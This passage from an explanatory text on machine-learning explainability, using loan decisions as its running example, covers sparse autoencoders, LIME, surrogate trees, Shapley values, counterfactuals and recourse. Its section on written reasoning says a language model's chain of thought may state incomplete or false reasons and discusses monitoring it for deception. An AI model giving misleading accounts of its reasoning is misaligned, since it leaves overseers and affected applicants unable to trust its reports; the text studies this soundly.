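A designer can also limit how many neurons are active at a time, without restricting the weights. Korznikov and colleagues used this method to produce the specialised neurons described earlier. One neuron responded to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story. Using descriptions of neurons to sort new texts gave the correct answer 86.6% of the time in their main model, compared with 60.5% in a dense model that predicted text equally well.

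They trained 35 models to measure how limiting the number of active neurons affects prediction. According to the formula they fitted, reducing that number from 64 to 8 raises the prediction loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide offsets the increase. This is a much better trade-off than the one for weight-sparse models. However, in the widest and sparsest model, 22.9% of the neurons almost never became active, so much of the extra width was wasted. These are also five-layer models of children's stories, and nobody knows whether the same formula would hold for a model that handles loan applications.

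### Sparse autoencoders

Few organisations that use language models can train their own, but a sparse autoencoder works on an existing model without changing it. It is a small, separate network that translates the activations of one of the model's layers into features that people may be able to name. It has many more features than the layer has numbers, but for each piece of text it uses only a few, adding them up to rebuild the original activations as closely as it can.

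The main setting is the number of features that can be active at once, often called *K*. Suppose that a layer's response to an applicant's letter consists of three unrelated features with strengths 3 (an apology), 2 (a job loss) and 1 (formal language). The squared strengths are 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 14:

| Features kept | What a reader sees | Share of the activations lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Apology, job loss, formal language | 0% |
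| 2 | Apology, job loss | 1 ÷ 14 = 7% |
| 1 | Apology | 5 ÷ 14 = 36% |

A shorter list of features is easier to read but accounts for less of what the model computed. The part left out may be small but still matter, because a feature's strength in one layer doesn't determine how much it affects the final answer.

A low reconstruction error doesn't show that the features are the model's own, either. Researchers usually can't check this because nobody knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues could check because each neuron in their sparse model was a known unit. They gave an autoencoder the right number of features and the right value of *K*, then compared the features it found with the real neurons on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The autoencoder lost only 3.8% of the signal, but its average match was 0.465. A transcoder, a related method that learns to predict a layer's output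 from its input, lost 1% and scored 0.709. The test covered one layer of one small model, though it gave the autoencoder information it wouldn't have in practice.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, lists several other failures. Some features never activate, and some are duplicates. One concept may split into several narrower ones. A narrow feature can also absorb part of a broader one, so that a feature for "missed payments" doesn't activate for missed mortgage payments because another feature covers them.

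The features an autoencoder learns also depend on the random seed used in training. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same layer of a Llama model, with the same data, shared only about 30% of their features. Researchers who name a feature should therefore be cautious about concluding that the model "has" that concept. In the same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a simple linear classifier on the raw activations detected unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests better than autoencoder features did, and the team gave autoencoders a lower priority. Autoencoders can still help researchers decide what to look for when they have no hypothesis yet.

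Long explanations are also a problem. Gao and colleagues point out that earlier circuits built from autoencoder features needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a model's behaviour.

An autoencoder can also be part of the decision model itself. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, built a network for tables whose final decision is a weighted sum of autoencoder features, and they used short rules to name the features. These are the results on three of their seven datasets, with scores that run from 0 to 1:

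| Task | Best of two readable models | XNNTab | XGBoost | Features active per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam email | 0.921 | 0.948 | 0.957 | 3.3 |
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.700 | 0.716 | 19 |
| Type of forest | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.942 | 115 |

The spam filter is a good compromise because a person can read three rules. Nobody would read 115 rules, and reading 19 for each applicant would gain a loan officer nothing, since an ordinary logistic regression does just as well on credit risk.

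Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable, which is too strong. The weighted sum is exact, but the rules used to name the features in it describe only some of the cases in which a feature is active. In census data, one rule covered 76% of the people who strongly activated its feature, and another covered only 24%.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This is by far the easiest view of a model to read. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes it as useful for monitoring and apparently informative about behaviour such as deception, but calls relying on it completely a brittle strategy.

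Most of a language model's computation happens in activations that never appear in the text it produces. A model might write that it recommends refusing an applicant because of a missed payment, when the tone of her letter also influenced the result. A reader can't tell from the text whether the stated reason is true, incomplete or false. A longer chain of thought doesn't solve this, because it may only add more sentences that the reader can't check.

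Written reasoning can also be more informative in one model than in the next. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that monitorability, or how well an observer can tell from such evidence what a model is doing, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. A lender that uses written reasoning to check its decisions would have to retest that reasoning whenever it changes models, for instance by removing a fact the reasoning cites and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

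## Approximating a complex model with a simpler explanation

A lender that keeps a complex model can still adjust its explanation by making it shorter, making it follow the model more closely, or limiting it to a narrower range of cases. Wachter and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between how closely an explanation approximates the model, how easy it is to understand and how wide a range of cases it holds for. They compare this to telling a driver which way is north. Pointing is enough for a short trip, but roads double back, so a driver going further needs longer directions.

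Suppose a neural network would score an applicant as follows, depending on how many credit accounts she has, with the rest of her file unchanged:

| Credit accounts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

She has 3 accounts, so she scores 7 and just misses the pass mark of 8. The lender could describe the effect of accounts in any of these ways:

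| Explanation | Range | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra account subtracts 1 point | 2 to 4 accounts | 0 |
| Each extra account adds 1 point | 0 to 6 accounts | 2.4 points |
| Accounts add 3 points each up to 2, subtract 1 each from 2 to 4, then add 2 each | 0 to 6 accounts | 0 |

The first two explanations are equally short but give opposite advice. If she believed the second, which is the best straight line over the whole range, she would open an account and drop to 6, whereas closing one would have taken her to 8. The third is exact everywhere, but few people would read twenty features described like that.

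Wachter and colleagues found a similar reversal in their own example. One of their lines described the curve accurately around the person's position but predicted a score of −10 for an input where the real score was 91.5.

### LIME

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a line of this kind around a single case. It works in four steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of the case by changing features at random, and runs the black box on each copy.
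2. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with distance from the original. A common formula is exp(−distance² ÷ width²), where the user sets the width.
3. It fits a linear model to the black box's outputs, minimising the squared errors multiplied by those weights.
4. It keeps only a few features, up to a number that the user chooses, and sets the weights of the others to zero.

In the example, suppose LIME makes one copy for each number of accounts from 0 to 6. For the same network, LIME estimates that each account subtracts 0.7 points with a width of 1, adds 0.5 points with a width of 2, and adds 0.8 points with a width of 3.

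The user also decides how to alter the copies and how many to make. Two runs with the same settings can produce different weights because the alterations are random, though making more copies reduces the difference.

A LIME explanation describes roughly how the output responds when inputs change near one case. It contains no information about the network's weights or layers. A feature with a coefficient of zero may have no effect near that case, or its effect may have been too small to be included.

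An approximate explanation can still reveal a serious fault. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies, and LIME marked the snow in the picture as important. The classifier had learned to associate snow with wolves. People could therefore see that it would fail on a wolf in a green field without examining its individual neurons.

### Global surrogate trees

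A global surrogate covers every case. The lender runs its black box on, say, 50,000 past applications and trains a decision tree to predict the black box's decisions, rather than whether the borrowers repaid. It then measures the tree's fidelity on applications that it kept out of training. With invented figures, the results might be:

| Tree | Applicants covered | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 leaves | All | 88% |
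| 16 leaves | All | 95% |
| 4 leaves | Self-employed only | 95% |

The lender chooses how many leaves the tree has and which applicants it covers, so here it can reach 95% fidelity either by adding leaves or by covering fewer applicants.

The 16-leaf tree reproduces 95% of the network's decisions on applicants like these with a few rules, but the network itself may not contain any such rules. Even if the tree splits first on missed payments, the network may not check them first, or as a separate step at all. The 95% figure may also be wrong for kinds of applicant that were rare among the 50,000.

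### Shapley values

A feature attribution is a list of scores. Unlike a tree or a LIME line, it predicts nothing by itself, as Subhash and colleagues point out. The best-known attributions are Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. SHAP takes the difference between an applicant's score and the average score, and uses Shapley values to divide it among her features.

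Suppose a network uses only income and missed payments, and the applicant has a low income and one missed payment. The lender fills in anything "unknown" with other applicants' values and averages the resulting scores:

| What the lender treats as known | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 9 |
| Her income | 7 |
| Her missed payment | 8 |
| Both | 3 |

If the lender reveals her income first, it lowers the score by 2, and the missed payment then lowers it by 4. In the opposite order, the missed payment lowers it by 1 and her income by 5. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

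income = (−2 − 5) ÷ 2 = −3.5

missed payment = (−4 − 1) ÷ 2 = −2.5

The values add up to −6, the gap between 9 and 3. Her payment record has a value of −2.5, but an average record would raise her score by 4 points, to 7. With a pass mark of 6, someone who added 2.5 to her score of 3 would wrongly conclude that she would still fail.

The user chooses the comparison group, and that choice can change the sign of a Shapley value. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and the group's average. In the lender's three-parameter score, an income of £40,000 has a Shapley value of +2 if the average applicant earns £30,000 and −2 if the average is £50,000. The user also decides how exact the calculation should be. The number of combinations of known and unknown features rises from 4 with two features to 1,048,576 with 20, so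 software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample.

The explanation also depends on how the lender fills in unknown features. Suppose a network uses missed payments and ignores late fees, but the two always match in past data, and the applicant's missed payment puts her 2 points below average. If the lender fills in unknown features from random applicants, missed payments get −2 and late fees get 0. If it uses only applicants who match her known features, the missed payment can be inferred from the late fee, and each feature gets −1. The second method assigns half of the 2-point drop to a feature that the network never uses. An auditor checking what a model uses would want the first method, even though it runs the model on impossible applicants, such as one with a late fee but no missed payment.

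### Choosing the mix of properties directly

LIME's width setting affects range, fidelity and stability all at once, which makes it hard to use as a control. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, let the user set the importance of each property instead. Their method finds the explanations that minimise

λ₁ × unfaithfulness + λ₂ × instability + λ₃ × complexity

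Unfaithfulness is the squared gap between an explanation's weights and the model's slope at each case. Instability is the squared difference between explanations of different cases, and complexity is the total size of the weights. Designers can also penalise differences between the weights given to similar features, such as neighbouring pixels.

For example, suppose an extra £10,000 of income adds 3 points for one applicant and 1 point for another who is very similar. If the lender cares only about faithfulness and stability, the best weights for income are:

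| Importance of faithfulness | Importance of stability | First applicant's explanation | Second applicant's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.11 | 1.89 |

Giving stability more weight makes the two explanations more alike but less accurate. An auditor would choose the first row, but a lender whose customers compare their letters might prefer the third.

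A penalty on complexity can also make an explanation understate the features it keeps. Suppose the true slopes are 3 for income and 0.4 for years in the job, and the lender gives faithfulness and complexity a weight of 0.5 each. The best explanation then has a weight of 0 for years in the job, which makes it shorter, but its weight for income is only 2.5.

Tadesse and colleagues tested LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the model's slope over randomly altered copies of a case, on simple formulas. Widening the neighbourhood around the case, which is meant to make explanations more stable, made them less stable and less faithful on some formulas. On a cubic formula, it made SmoothGrad's explanations less faithful without making them any more stable. The slope of *x*³ is 3*x*², and averaging it over copies with a spread of δ gives 3*x*² + 3δ². Every explanation therefore shifts by the same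 amount, which makes it wrong but leaves the differences between explanations unchanged.

Their own method gave better trade-offs on most of the formulas. The test favoured it because they scored every method on the quantities that theirs minimises, and they didn't test whether people understood the results better. The λ values have no natural units, so a lender would have to look at the explanations each value produces before choosing one. MOFAE, another method from 2024, generates many near-optimal explanations for the user to choose from, but the user can't specify a particular balance.

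### The formal limit

No choice of settings can make a simple explanation exact if the model is truly complex. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves this using Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length of the shortest computer program that computes a function. For a model *f* and an explanation *g*,

if *K*(*g*) < *K*(*f*) − *c*, then *g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*) for at least one input *x*

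where *c* is a constant that depends on the programming language. The proof is short. If the explanation's program gave the model's answer for every input, it would also be a program for the model, so the model's shortest program couldn't be any longer.

The theorem depends on its definitions of explanation and complexity. Rao defines an explanation as a function that gives an output for every input. A surrogate tree fits this definition, but a Shapley list or a statement about one applicant doesn't. Complexity also doesn't depend on the number of weights. If a network with a million weights in effect refuses everyone with more than two missed payments, one sentence explains its decisions perfectly. Nobody can calculate *K* in general, so the lender can't find out in advance whether its network is this simple.

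The theorem also doesn't show how often the explanation is wrong. The one input it gets wrong might be an applicant aged 200. Rao argues that the average error must also be above zero, but this doesn't follow if all the errors fall on inputs that never occur.

Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can read, and negligible error. This is a good reason not to demand short, exact explanations of every model. A regulator could still require 99% fidelity on refusals, and a lender that couldn't achieve it would have to use a simpler model.

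A surrogate's rare errors can also become common when the mix of cases changes. Suppose a surrogate is wrong about half of the applicants who work abroad and right about everyone else. If 4% of applicants work abroad, its fidelity is 98%. If the lender opens a branch near an airport and that share rises to 24%, fidelity falls to 88%, although neither the model nor the surrogate has changed. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) proves a general version of this result for any group of cases on which an explanation is systematically wrong.

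### Whether an unfaithful explanation can help

Rudin argues against post-hoc explanations in high-stakes decisions partly because they can misrepresent the model. If an explanation disagrees with the black box in 10% of cases, the person who receives it can't tell whether hers is one of them. Even when the two agree, they may rely on different features. Her example is COMPAS, a tool for predicting rearrest. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race had an effect, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS might depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. If COMPAS uses age in a way that the simple model couldn't represent, part of age's effect may have appeared as an effect of race.

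Fleisher thinks this objection must also assume that an explanation probably can't give anyone much understanding if it works differently from the model and makes some errors. He rejects that assumption because scientific models often give understanding despite such differences and errors. To explain why vampire bats share food, biologists use a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Leaving out other real causes makes it easier to see the one they are studying, which is that bats do better in the long run if they feed those that feed them. A surrogate that ignores most of a network's features might isolate a pattern in the same way.

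A surrogate that leaves out a protected attribute is a hard test for both views. Suppose a lender's network refuses 50 women whom it would have approved if they had been men, and 45 of those women work part-time. The lender fits one surrogate using income and missed payments, then a second that can also use part-time work:

| | Women refused (of 500) | Men refused (of 500) | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
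| Network | 150 | 100 | |
| First surrogate | 100 | 100 | 95% |
| Second surrogate | 145 | 105 | 99% |

The first surrogate supports Fleisher's view for some of the applicants. It agrees with the network about 200 refusals, and if low income or missed payments caused them, those applicants learn something true and useful. It doesn't explain the decisions about the 50 women, but the lender could notice this by checking fidelity separately for men (100%) and women (90%).

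The second surrogate supports Rudin's argument, because adding a feature raised its fidelity but made its explanation more misleading. It passes the usual check, with 99% fidelity for both sexes, but would give 45 women a false reason for their refusal. One of them might move to full-time work and find that the network still refuses her.

Fleisher's account doesn't support the second surrogate. He holds that the reasons used to justify a decision to the person affected must be the ones that actually led to it, and he treats simplicity as only weak evidence that a false assumption is helpful. An omission is harmless when the reader is asking about something else, but this surrogate omits the reason the network refused these women, which is what they are asking for.

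A lender should therefore never use a surrogate to show that a model doesn't discriminate. It could instead change the recorded sex on each application and rerun the network, which would reveal the 50 decisions directly. A readable model would have made the problem visible from the start, as the scoring table for Taiwanese credit card customers did. Rudin's argument is weaker against using a surrogate to look for faults. Relying on snow to identify wolves was a real fault however faithful LIME's explanation was, and the developers could confirm it with new photographs.

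### Disagreement and instability

Two methods can give different explanations of the same decision without either being wrong. Suppose a network gives the same score to any income below £20,000, and an applicant earns £12,000. With a narrow neighbourhood, LIME gives income no weight, because small changes to it don't affect her score. A Shapley calculation might give income as the main reason for her low score, because it compares her with an average applicant on £35,000. Before choosing a method, the lender has to decide whether its letter should explain the effect of small changes or the difference from an average applicant. Otherwise it could look at both explanations and choose the more convenient one.

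Explanations can also change when the lender retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) argues that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete (ranking every feature). If income and debt-to-income ratio carry nearly the same information, one version of the model may rely mostly on income and the next mostly on the ratio. A faithful ranking then has to change unless the two features are tied.

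Caraker and colleagues report unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their comparison with a coin flip applies only to features that play almost identical roles, because a clearly stronger feature would usually still rank higher. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, so the 68% figure needs confirmation from others.

Li compared models of different types, using 10,000 invented credit scores from a known formula:

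score = 850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × delinquencies − 100 × utilisation

History ranges evenly from 0 to 50, so the average person is 12.5 away from the middle, and the correct average size of its Shapley value is 2.5 × 12.5 = 31.25. Li trained five accurate models and applied SHAP to each:

| Feature | Correct value | Random forest | Support vector machine | Multi-layer perceptron | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
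|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiries | 37.5 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 41.8 |
| History | 31.25 | 29.6 | 27.7 | 30.5 | 35.4 | 31.4 |
| Utilisation | 25 | 24 | 22.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 23.7 |
| Delinquencies | 24 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 23.4 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

Li uses the table to show that equally accurate models produce different explanations, even for a simple linear formula. But the disagreement is mild. All five models rank inquiries first and history second, and two reverse the order of the last two features, whose correct values differ by only 1 point. The features in this test were independent, so a real dataset with correlated features could produce much larger differences.

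### Keeping many explanations

Since no single explanation is reliable everywhere, Li proposes keeping a set of them, called a Rashomon Explanation. Each explanation must be close to the true pattern in the data and must help a model predict almost as well as possible. Li builds the set with three language model agents: one writes an explanation, another uses it to make predictions, and the third revises the instructions when the predictions are poor. In each round, the system hides 20% of the features so that the explanations don't all depend on the same ones. It runs the process several times from differently worded instructions, then combines the results.

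In a preliminary test on the invented credit scores, GPT-4o had a typical error of 5.97 points without an explanation, 3.36 with one that contained 10% noise, and 0.81 with the correct one. The improvement is not surprising, because the correct explanation nearly reveals the formula. Li also reports that the full system predicted better than existing methods on three tasks, including customer churn and patient survival, but leaves for later work the question of whether people find the explanations useful.

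The proof that such a set exists assumes that a badly unfaithful explanation can't lead to near-optimal predictions. The part-time surrogate shows how this assumption can fail, because it gave a false reason and still predicted 99% of the network's decisions. Li's "fidelity" also means closeness to the true pattern in the data rather than to a particular model. The combined explanation could therefore accurately describe what makes borrowers default without describing why the lender's network refused someone.

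Other researchers keep many models instead. Caraker and colleagues average SHAP values over at least 25 retrained versions and report ties where the order is uncertain. In *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, Li, Barnard and Deng (2026) look for a small set of good models whose attributions differ as much as possible. They report covering a comparable or wider range of attributions with up to about 100 times fewer models than an exhaustive search.

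A range is useful to a developer or auditor who wants to know which conclusions would still hold after retraining. In Li's table, the value for history is between 27.7 and 35.4 in every model. A range is less useful to an applicant, because only one model was used to assess her application. If 24 of 25 versions rely mainly on income but the one in use relies on debt, an average over all 25 would give her the wrong reason. The lender should explain her refusal using the model that produced it, and could use the other versions to decide whether that model's reasons are stable enough to act on.

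## Explaining a decision by the conditions it depended on

A lender can also explain a refusal by running its network on altered versions of the application until one passes, then telling the applicant what it changed. This explanation can't differ from the network's results, as a surrogate's approximation can, because the network itself scored the altered application. But many altered applications would pass, so the lender has to choose which to report.

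### Finding the nearest case with a different result

Wachter and colleagues report the altered application closest to the real one. Their search looks for the case *x*′ that minimises

λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the applicant's actual file, *f*(*x*′) is the model's score for the altered file, and *y*′ is the score she needs. The squared term grows as the altered file's score gets further from *y*′, *d* measures how much the altered file differs from the actual one, and λ sets how much missing the target score counts relative to changing the file. The computer solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the score is close enough to the target. The software that trains a model by adjusting its weights can also run this search, which holds the weights fixed and adjusts the data. The search sometimes settles on an answer that is better only than similar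 ones, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result.

To measure distance, they add up the changes in all the features, dividing each by that feature's typical spread:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = the sum, over all features, of |change in the feature| ÷ MAD of the feature

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. Suppose five applicants earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £100,000. The median is £30,000, the distances from it are £10,000, £5,000, £0, £10,000 and £70,000, and the median of those distances is £10,000. The one high income hardly affects the MAD, but it raises the standard deviation to about £29,000. The MAD is not usable for some features. For example, if more than half of applicants have no missed payments, the MAD for missed payments is zero, and the lender has to find another scale.

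The law student mentioned earlier, who needed an exam score of 33.0 instead of 30.5, shows why scaling matters. Without scaling, the search suggested an exam score of 31.2 and a rise in earlier grades from 3.3 to 4.4, on a scale that usually stops at 4.0. It tended to change the grades because their values are small. After Wachter and colleagues divided each feature by its standard deviation, the search changed only the exam score. The first version of the search also changed the student's race, which the data record as 0 or 1, to −0.65. They fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the nearer result.

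In their other example, a network estimated the risk of diabetes for women of Pima heritage on a scale from 0 to 1, and the search was for changes that would bring the risk to about 0.5. One woman's risk would have been about 0.5 if her insulin level two hours after a glucose test had been 154.3. Another would have needed both a glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. These explanations are short, but they name measurements that a patient can't change directly, so she would still need a doctor to tell her what to do.

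### How the distance decides the reason

Suppose a lender uses the formula

score = 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt

with both amounts in thousands of pounds, and approves anyone who scores at least 1.0. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and a debt of £10,000 scores 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5. She would have passed with an income of £40,000 or with a debt of £5,000. Which of these is nearer depends on the spreads:

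| Typical spread of income | Typical spread of debt | Distance to an income of £40,000 | Distance to a debt of £5,000 | Reason the lender gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | £2,000 | 10 ÷ 10 = 1 | 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 | Income too low |
| £4,000 | £5,000 | 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 | 5 ÷ 5 = 1 | Debt too high |

The two rows have the same formula, pass mark and applicant, and differ only in the lender's other customers. If those customers' incomes vary more than twice as much as their debts, the explanation she receives will be about her income. If their incomes vary less than that, it will be about her debt.

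The result also depends on how the changes are added up. With the spreads in the first row, the smallest change by ordinary straight-line distance would be to raise her income by about £8,600 and cut her debt by about £700. Straight-line distance squares the changes, so one large change counts for more than two smaller ones with the same total. Wachter and colleagues add up the absolute changes instead because this tends to alter fewer features and so gives a shorter explanation.

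Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that the spread of the data has little to do with how hard a change is for the person who has to make it. Scaled by one lender's data, $5,000 of income might be equivalent to a year in the job, while a competitor's data might make it $10,000. Effort would be a better measure, but it varies from person to person. To estimate it, a lender would have to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, and few people would want their bank to collect that information. The lender can avoid most of the problem by giving the applicant both options and letting her choose.

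### What the designer can adjust

*DiCE*, a widely used method from *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019), searches for several counterfactuals at once and rewards them for being different. For two counterfactuals at a distance *D* from each other, its diversity score is

1 − (1 ÷ (1 + *D*))²

With the first pair of spreads, the income option and the debt option are 3.5 apart and score 0.95. Incomes of £40,000 and £41,000 are only 0.1 apart and score 0.17, so the method would rarely offer both. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) instead requires each new counterfactual to be at least a minimum distance from the earlier ones. Later options then tend to require bigger changes from the applicant, and each takes longer to compute.

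Giving the applicant more options also reveals more of the model. If she knows that the formula is linear, she can infer from the two options above that £1 of debt counts as much as £2 of income. She can then work out the lender's entire rule, which is to approve anyone whose income minus twice their debt is at least £20,000. This helps her, but Barocas and colleagues expect companies to avoid explanations that give away their models.

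The designer also decides which features the search may change. *DECE* (2020), an interactive tool, lets users choose these features and set a range for each. Lenders have a good reason to exclude age and race, since nobody can act on advice to change them. But de Vries, in *“What if…?”-explanations*, asks whether leaving them out might cover up discrimination. A lender can run the search once with only the features people can change, to produce advice, and again with all the features, to check for discrimination.

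Even the second search can miss discrimination if it covers only a few people. One version of the paper by Wachter and colleagues shows four law students, all with race recorded as 0, and after scaling none of their explanations involves a meaningful change of race. Another version includes two students with race recorded as 1. According to both of their explanations, they would have had an average prediction if they had scored higher on the exam and been white. The model depended on race, but the explanations for white students didn't show this.

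Realism is a separate setting, because a search that only minimises distance may suggest a file that no real applicant could have. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) prevents this with rules that forbid impossible combinations of values. The rules leave fewer options to choose from. On US census data, the average distance between the suggested options was 16.1, about a quarter less than the 21.7 for *DiCE*. The diversity scores were almost the same (0.959 against 0.976), because the score is close to its maximum once the options are moderately far apart.

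### Changing a file and acting in the world

A counterfactual describes a different file, while an applicant has to do something that produces that file. Researchers call advice on how to reverse a decision recourse. In *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020), Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera show how far the two can differ. Someone with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 applies to a lender that approves people if

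salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000

She reaches only $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But suppose people in her position save 30% of what they earn. If her salary rises by $10,000 to $85,000, her savings rise by $3,000, and her total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000. She therefore needs a smaller raise than the $25,000 implied by the salary counterfactual.

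Acting on a counterfactual can also have side effects that cancel its benefit. Karimi and colleagues describe a farming team that moves its rice to higher ground to follow a counterfactual with a higher elevation. Higher ground is colder, so the predicted yield may not improve. Similarly, the earlier applicant changed jobs for a better salary but lost her credit for years of service. A lender should therefore say which facts need to stay the same as well as which need to change.

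To allow for such effects, the lender needs a model of what causes what, and Wachter and colleagues doubt that lenders can build accurate ones or explain them to the public. They also point out that people can use counterfactuals to check their records for errors. This defence works for errors. If the lender recorded a debt of £10,000 instead of £5,000, correcting the figure changes nothing else in the file, so the simple counterfactual gives the right answer. But an applicant who has to pay off £5,000 may need to work more hours or spend her savings, so the counterfactual has to take causes into account.

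She may also overshoot, as Barocas and colleagues note. Suppose a model gives higher scores to people who have spent two to four years in their job than to those who have spent five or more. Someone who follows advice to stay longer can end up worse off by staying too long. Designers can prevent this by requiring the score to rise steadily with time in the job.

### Advice that stops working

Recourse takes months, and the lender may retrain its model in that time. The nearest counterfactual is especially likely to fail under the new model because it only just passes under the old one. If the pass mark in the example rises from 1.0 to 1.05, an applicant who has raised her income to exactly £40,000 fails, while one who reached £42,000 scores 1.1 and passes. In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) prove more generally that when the boundary between approval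 and refusal shifts slightly at random, recourse that requires a smaller change is more likely to fail.

Some methods therefore look for robust recourse, which would still work under most of the models that might replace the current one. *ElliCE* (2026) does this for an approximation of the Rashomon set, the set of models that fit the data almost equally well, so its advice should hold for many of them. To get this reliability, the applicant may have to reach £46,000 instead of £40,000.

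Robust recourse advice may be harder for some people to follow than for others. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) tested three methods for producing such advice on 39 datasets. More robust advice tended to steer people towards the kinds of profile that had mostly succeeded in the past, and these usually reflect the habits of the majority. On most of the datasets where groups could be compared, greater robustness was associated with larger differences between groups in the burden of recourse.

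They propose that the lender share the work. If a proportion *p* of the possible new models would honour the advice, and the lender trains *k* of them, the chance that at least one honours it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With three models to choose from, a 50% chance that the advice will still hold rises to 87.5%, but a 10% chance rises only to 27%. The guarantee covers one applicant at a time, while the lender must use the same model for everybody. A model that approves one applicant who followed the advice may reject another who did the same. Ganesh and colleagues picked whichever model kept the most advice valid in their experiments, and this helped most where about half of the advice would have remained valid anyway. For a lender with few such cases, it would be simpler and more certain to judge returning applicants by the old model for a fixed period.

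Recourse advice can also stop working once people act on it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema et al., 2025) gives the example of a company that screens software engineers with a model that predicts skill from master's degrees and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. A degree makes people better engineers, whereas activity on GitHub is mostly a result of being a good engineer. If the company advises applicants to be more active, some will use tools that generate activity automatically. Activity then stops predicting skill, the retrained model no longer uses it, and the people who followed the advice are rejected again. Similarly, a loan applicant could improve her score by moving her debt to a relative's name, without becoming any more likely to repay.

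König and colleagues compared standard counterfactual advice with advice that recommends only changes that improve a person's actual qualification. In a simulation based on college admissions data, retraining the model cut the acceptance rate of people who had followed the counterfactual advice by nearly 80%. It didn't reduce the rate for people who had followed the other advice in any setting. The drop is probably close to a worst case, because the researchers made the effect of being qualified easier to change than the cause, and each setting had only one cause and one effect.

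Advice about causes isn't completely safe either. In one constructed example, rejected applicants earned a degree as advised, but the original model had picked them out by their lack of GitHub activity, a sign of low ability to work independently. Once 20% of the new training data came from these people, the retrained model rejected everyone with their profile.

### Removing parts of a language model's context

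People can test what a language model's decision depended on by removing or rewriting parts of its context, since the model has no fixed list of features to alter. For example, a lender that gives the model an application letter, a credit report and instructions can delete the credit report and see whether the recommendation changes. Because the model may answer the same input differently on different runs, the lender should compare probabilities or repeat each test many times.

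Deleting one part at a time fails when two parts contain the same information. Suppose that both the credit report and a bank statement mention a missed payment:

| Credit report | Bank statement | Chance that the model recommends refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Included | Included | 90% |
| Removed | Included | 90% |
| Included | Removed | 90% |
| Removed | Removed | 20% |

Each document appears irrelevant when it alone is deleted, although the missed payment accounts for almost the whole result. Each document's effect, averaged over the cases where the other is present and absent, is (0 + 70) ÷ 2 = 35 percentage points. ContextCite, which Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues at MIT introduced in 2024, uses this idea. It deletes random combinations of sentences, measures how likely the model still is to give the original answer, and fits a small linear model to the results, much as LIME does for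 a table. A few dozen runs are often enough. In 2025, the same group published a faster method, AT2, which learns to predict the effect of a deletion from the model's attention weights. Because AT2 uses the model's internal state, only someone with access to the weights can run it.

Rewriting part of an input is often more informative than deleting it. If the lender removes an applicant's whole letter, the decision may change just because the letter is missing. Changing only "one missed payment" to "no missed payments" tests whether that fact affected the decision. The lender can also test for bias by changing the name at the top. A model's own list of sources is a weaker guide to what its answer depended on, because the list may include a document that supports the answer but played no part in producing it.

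### Tracing an output to training data

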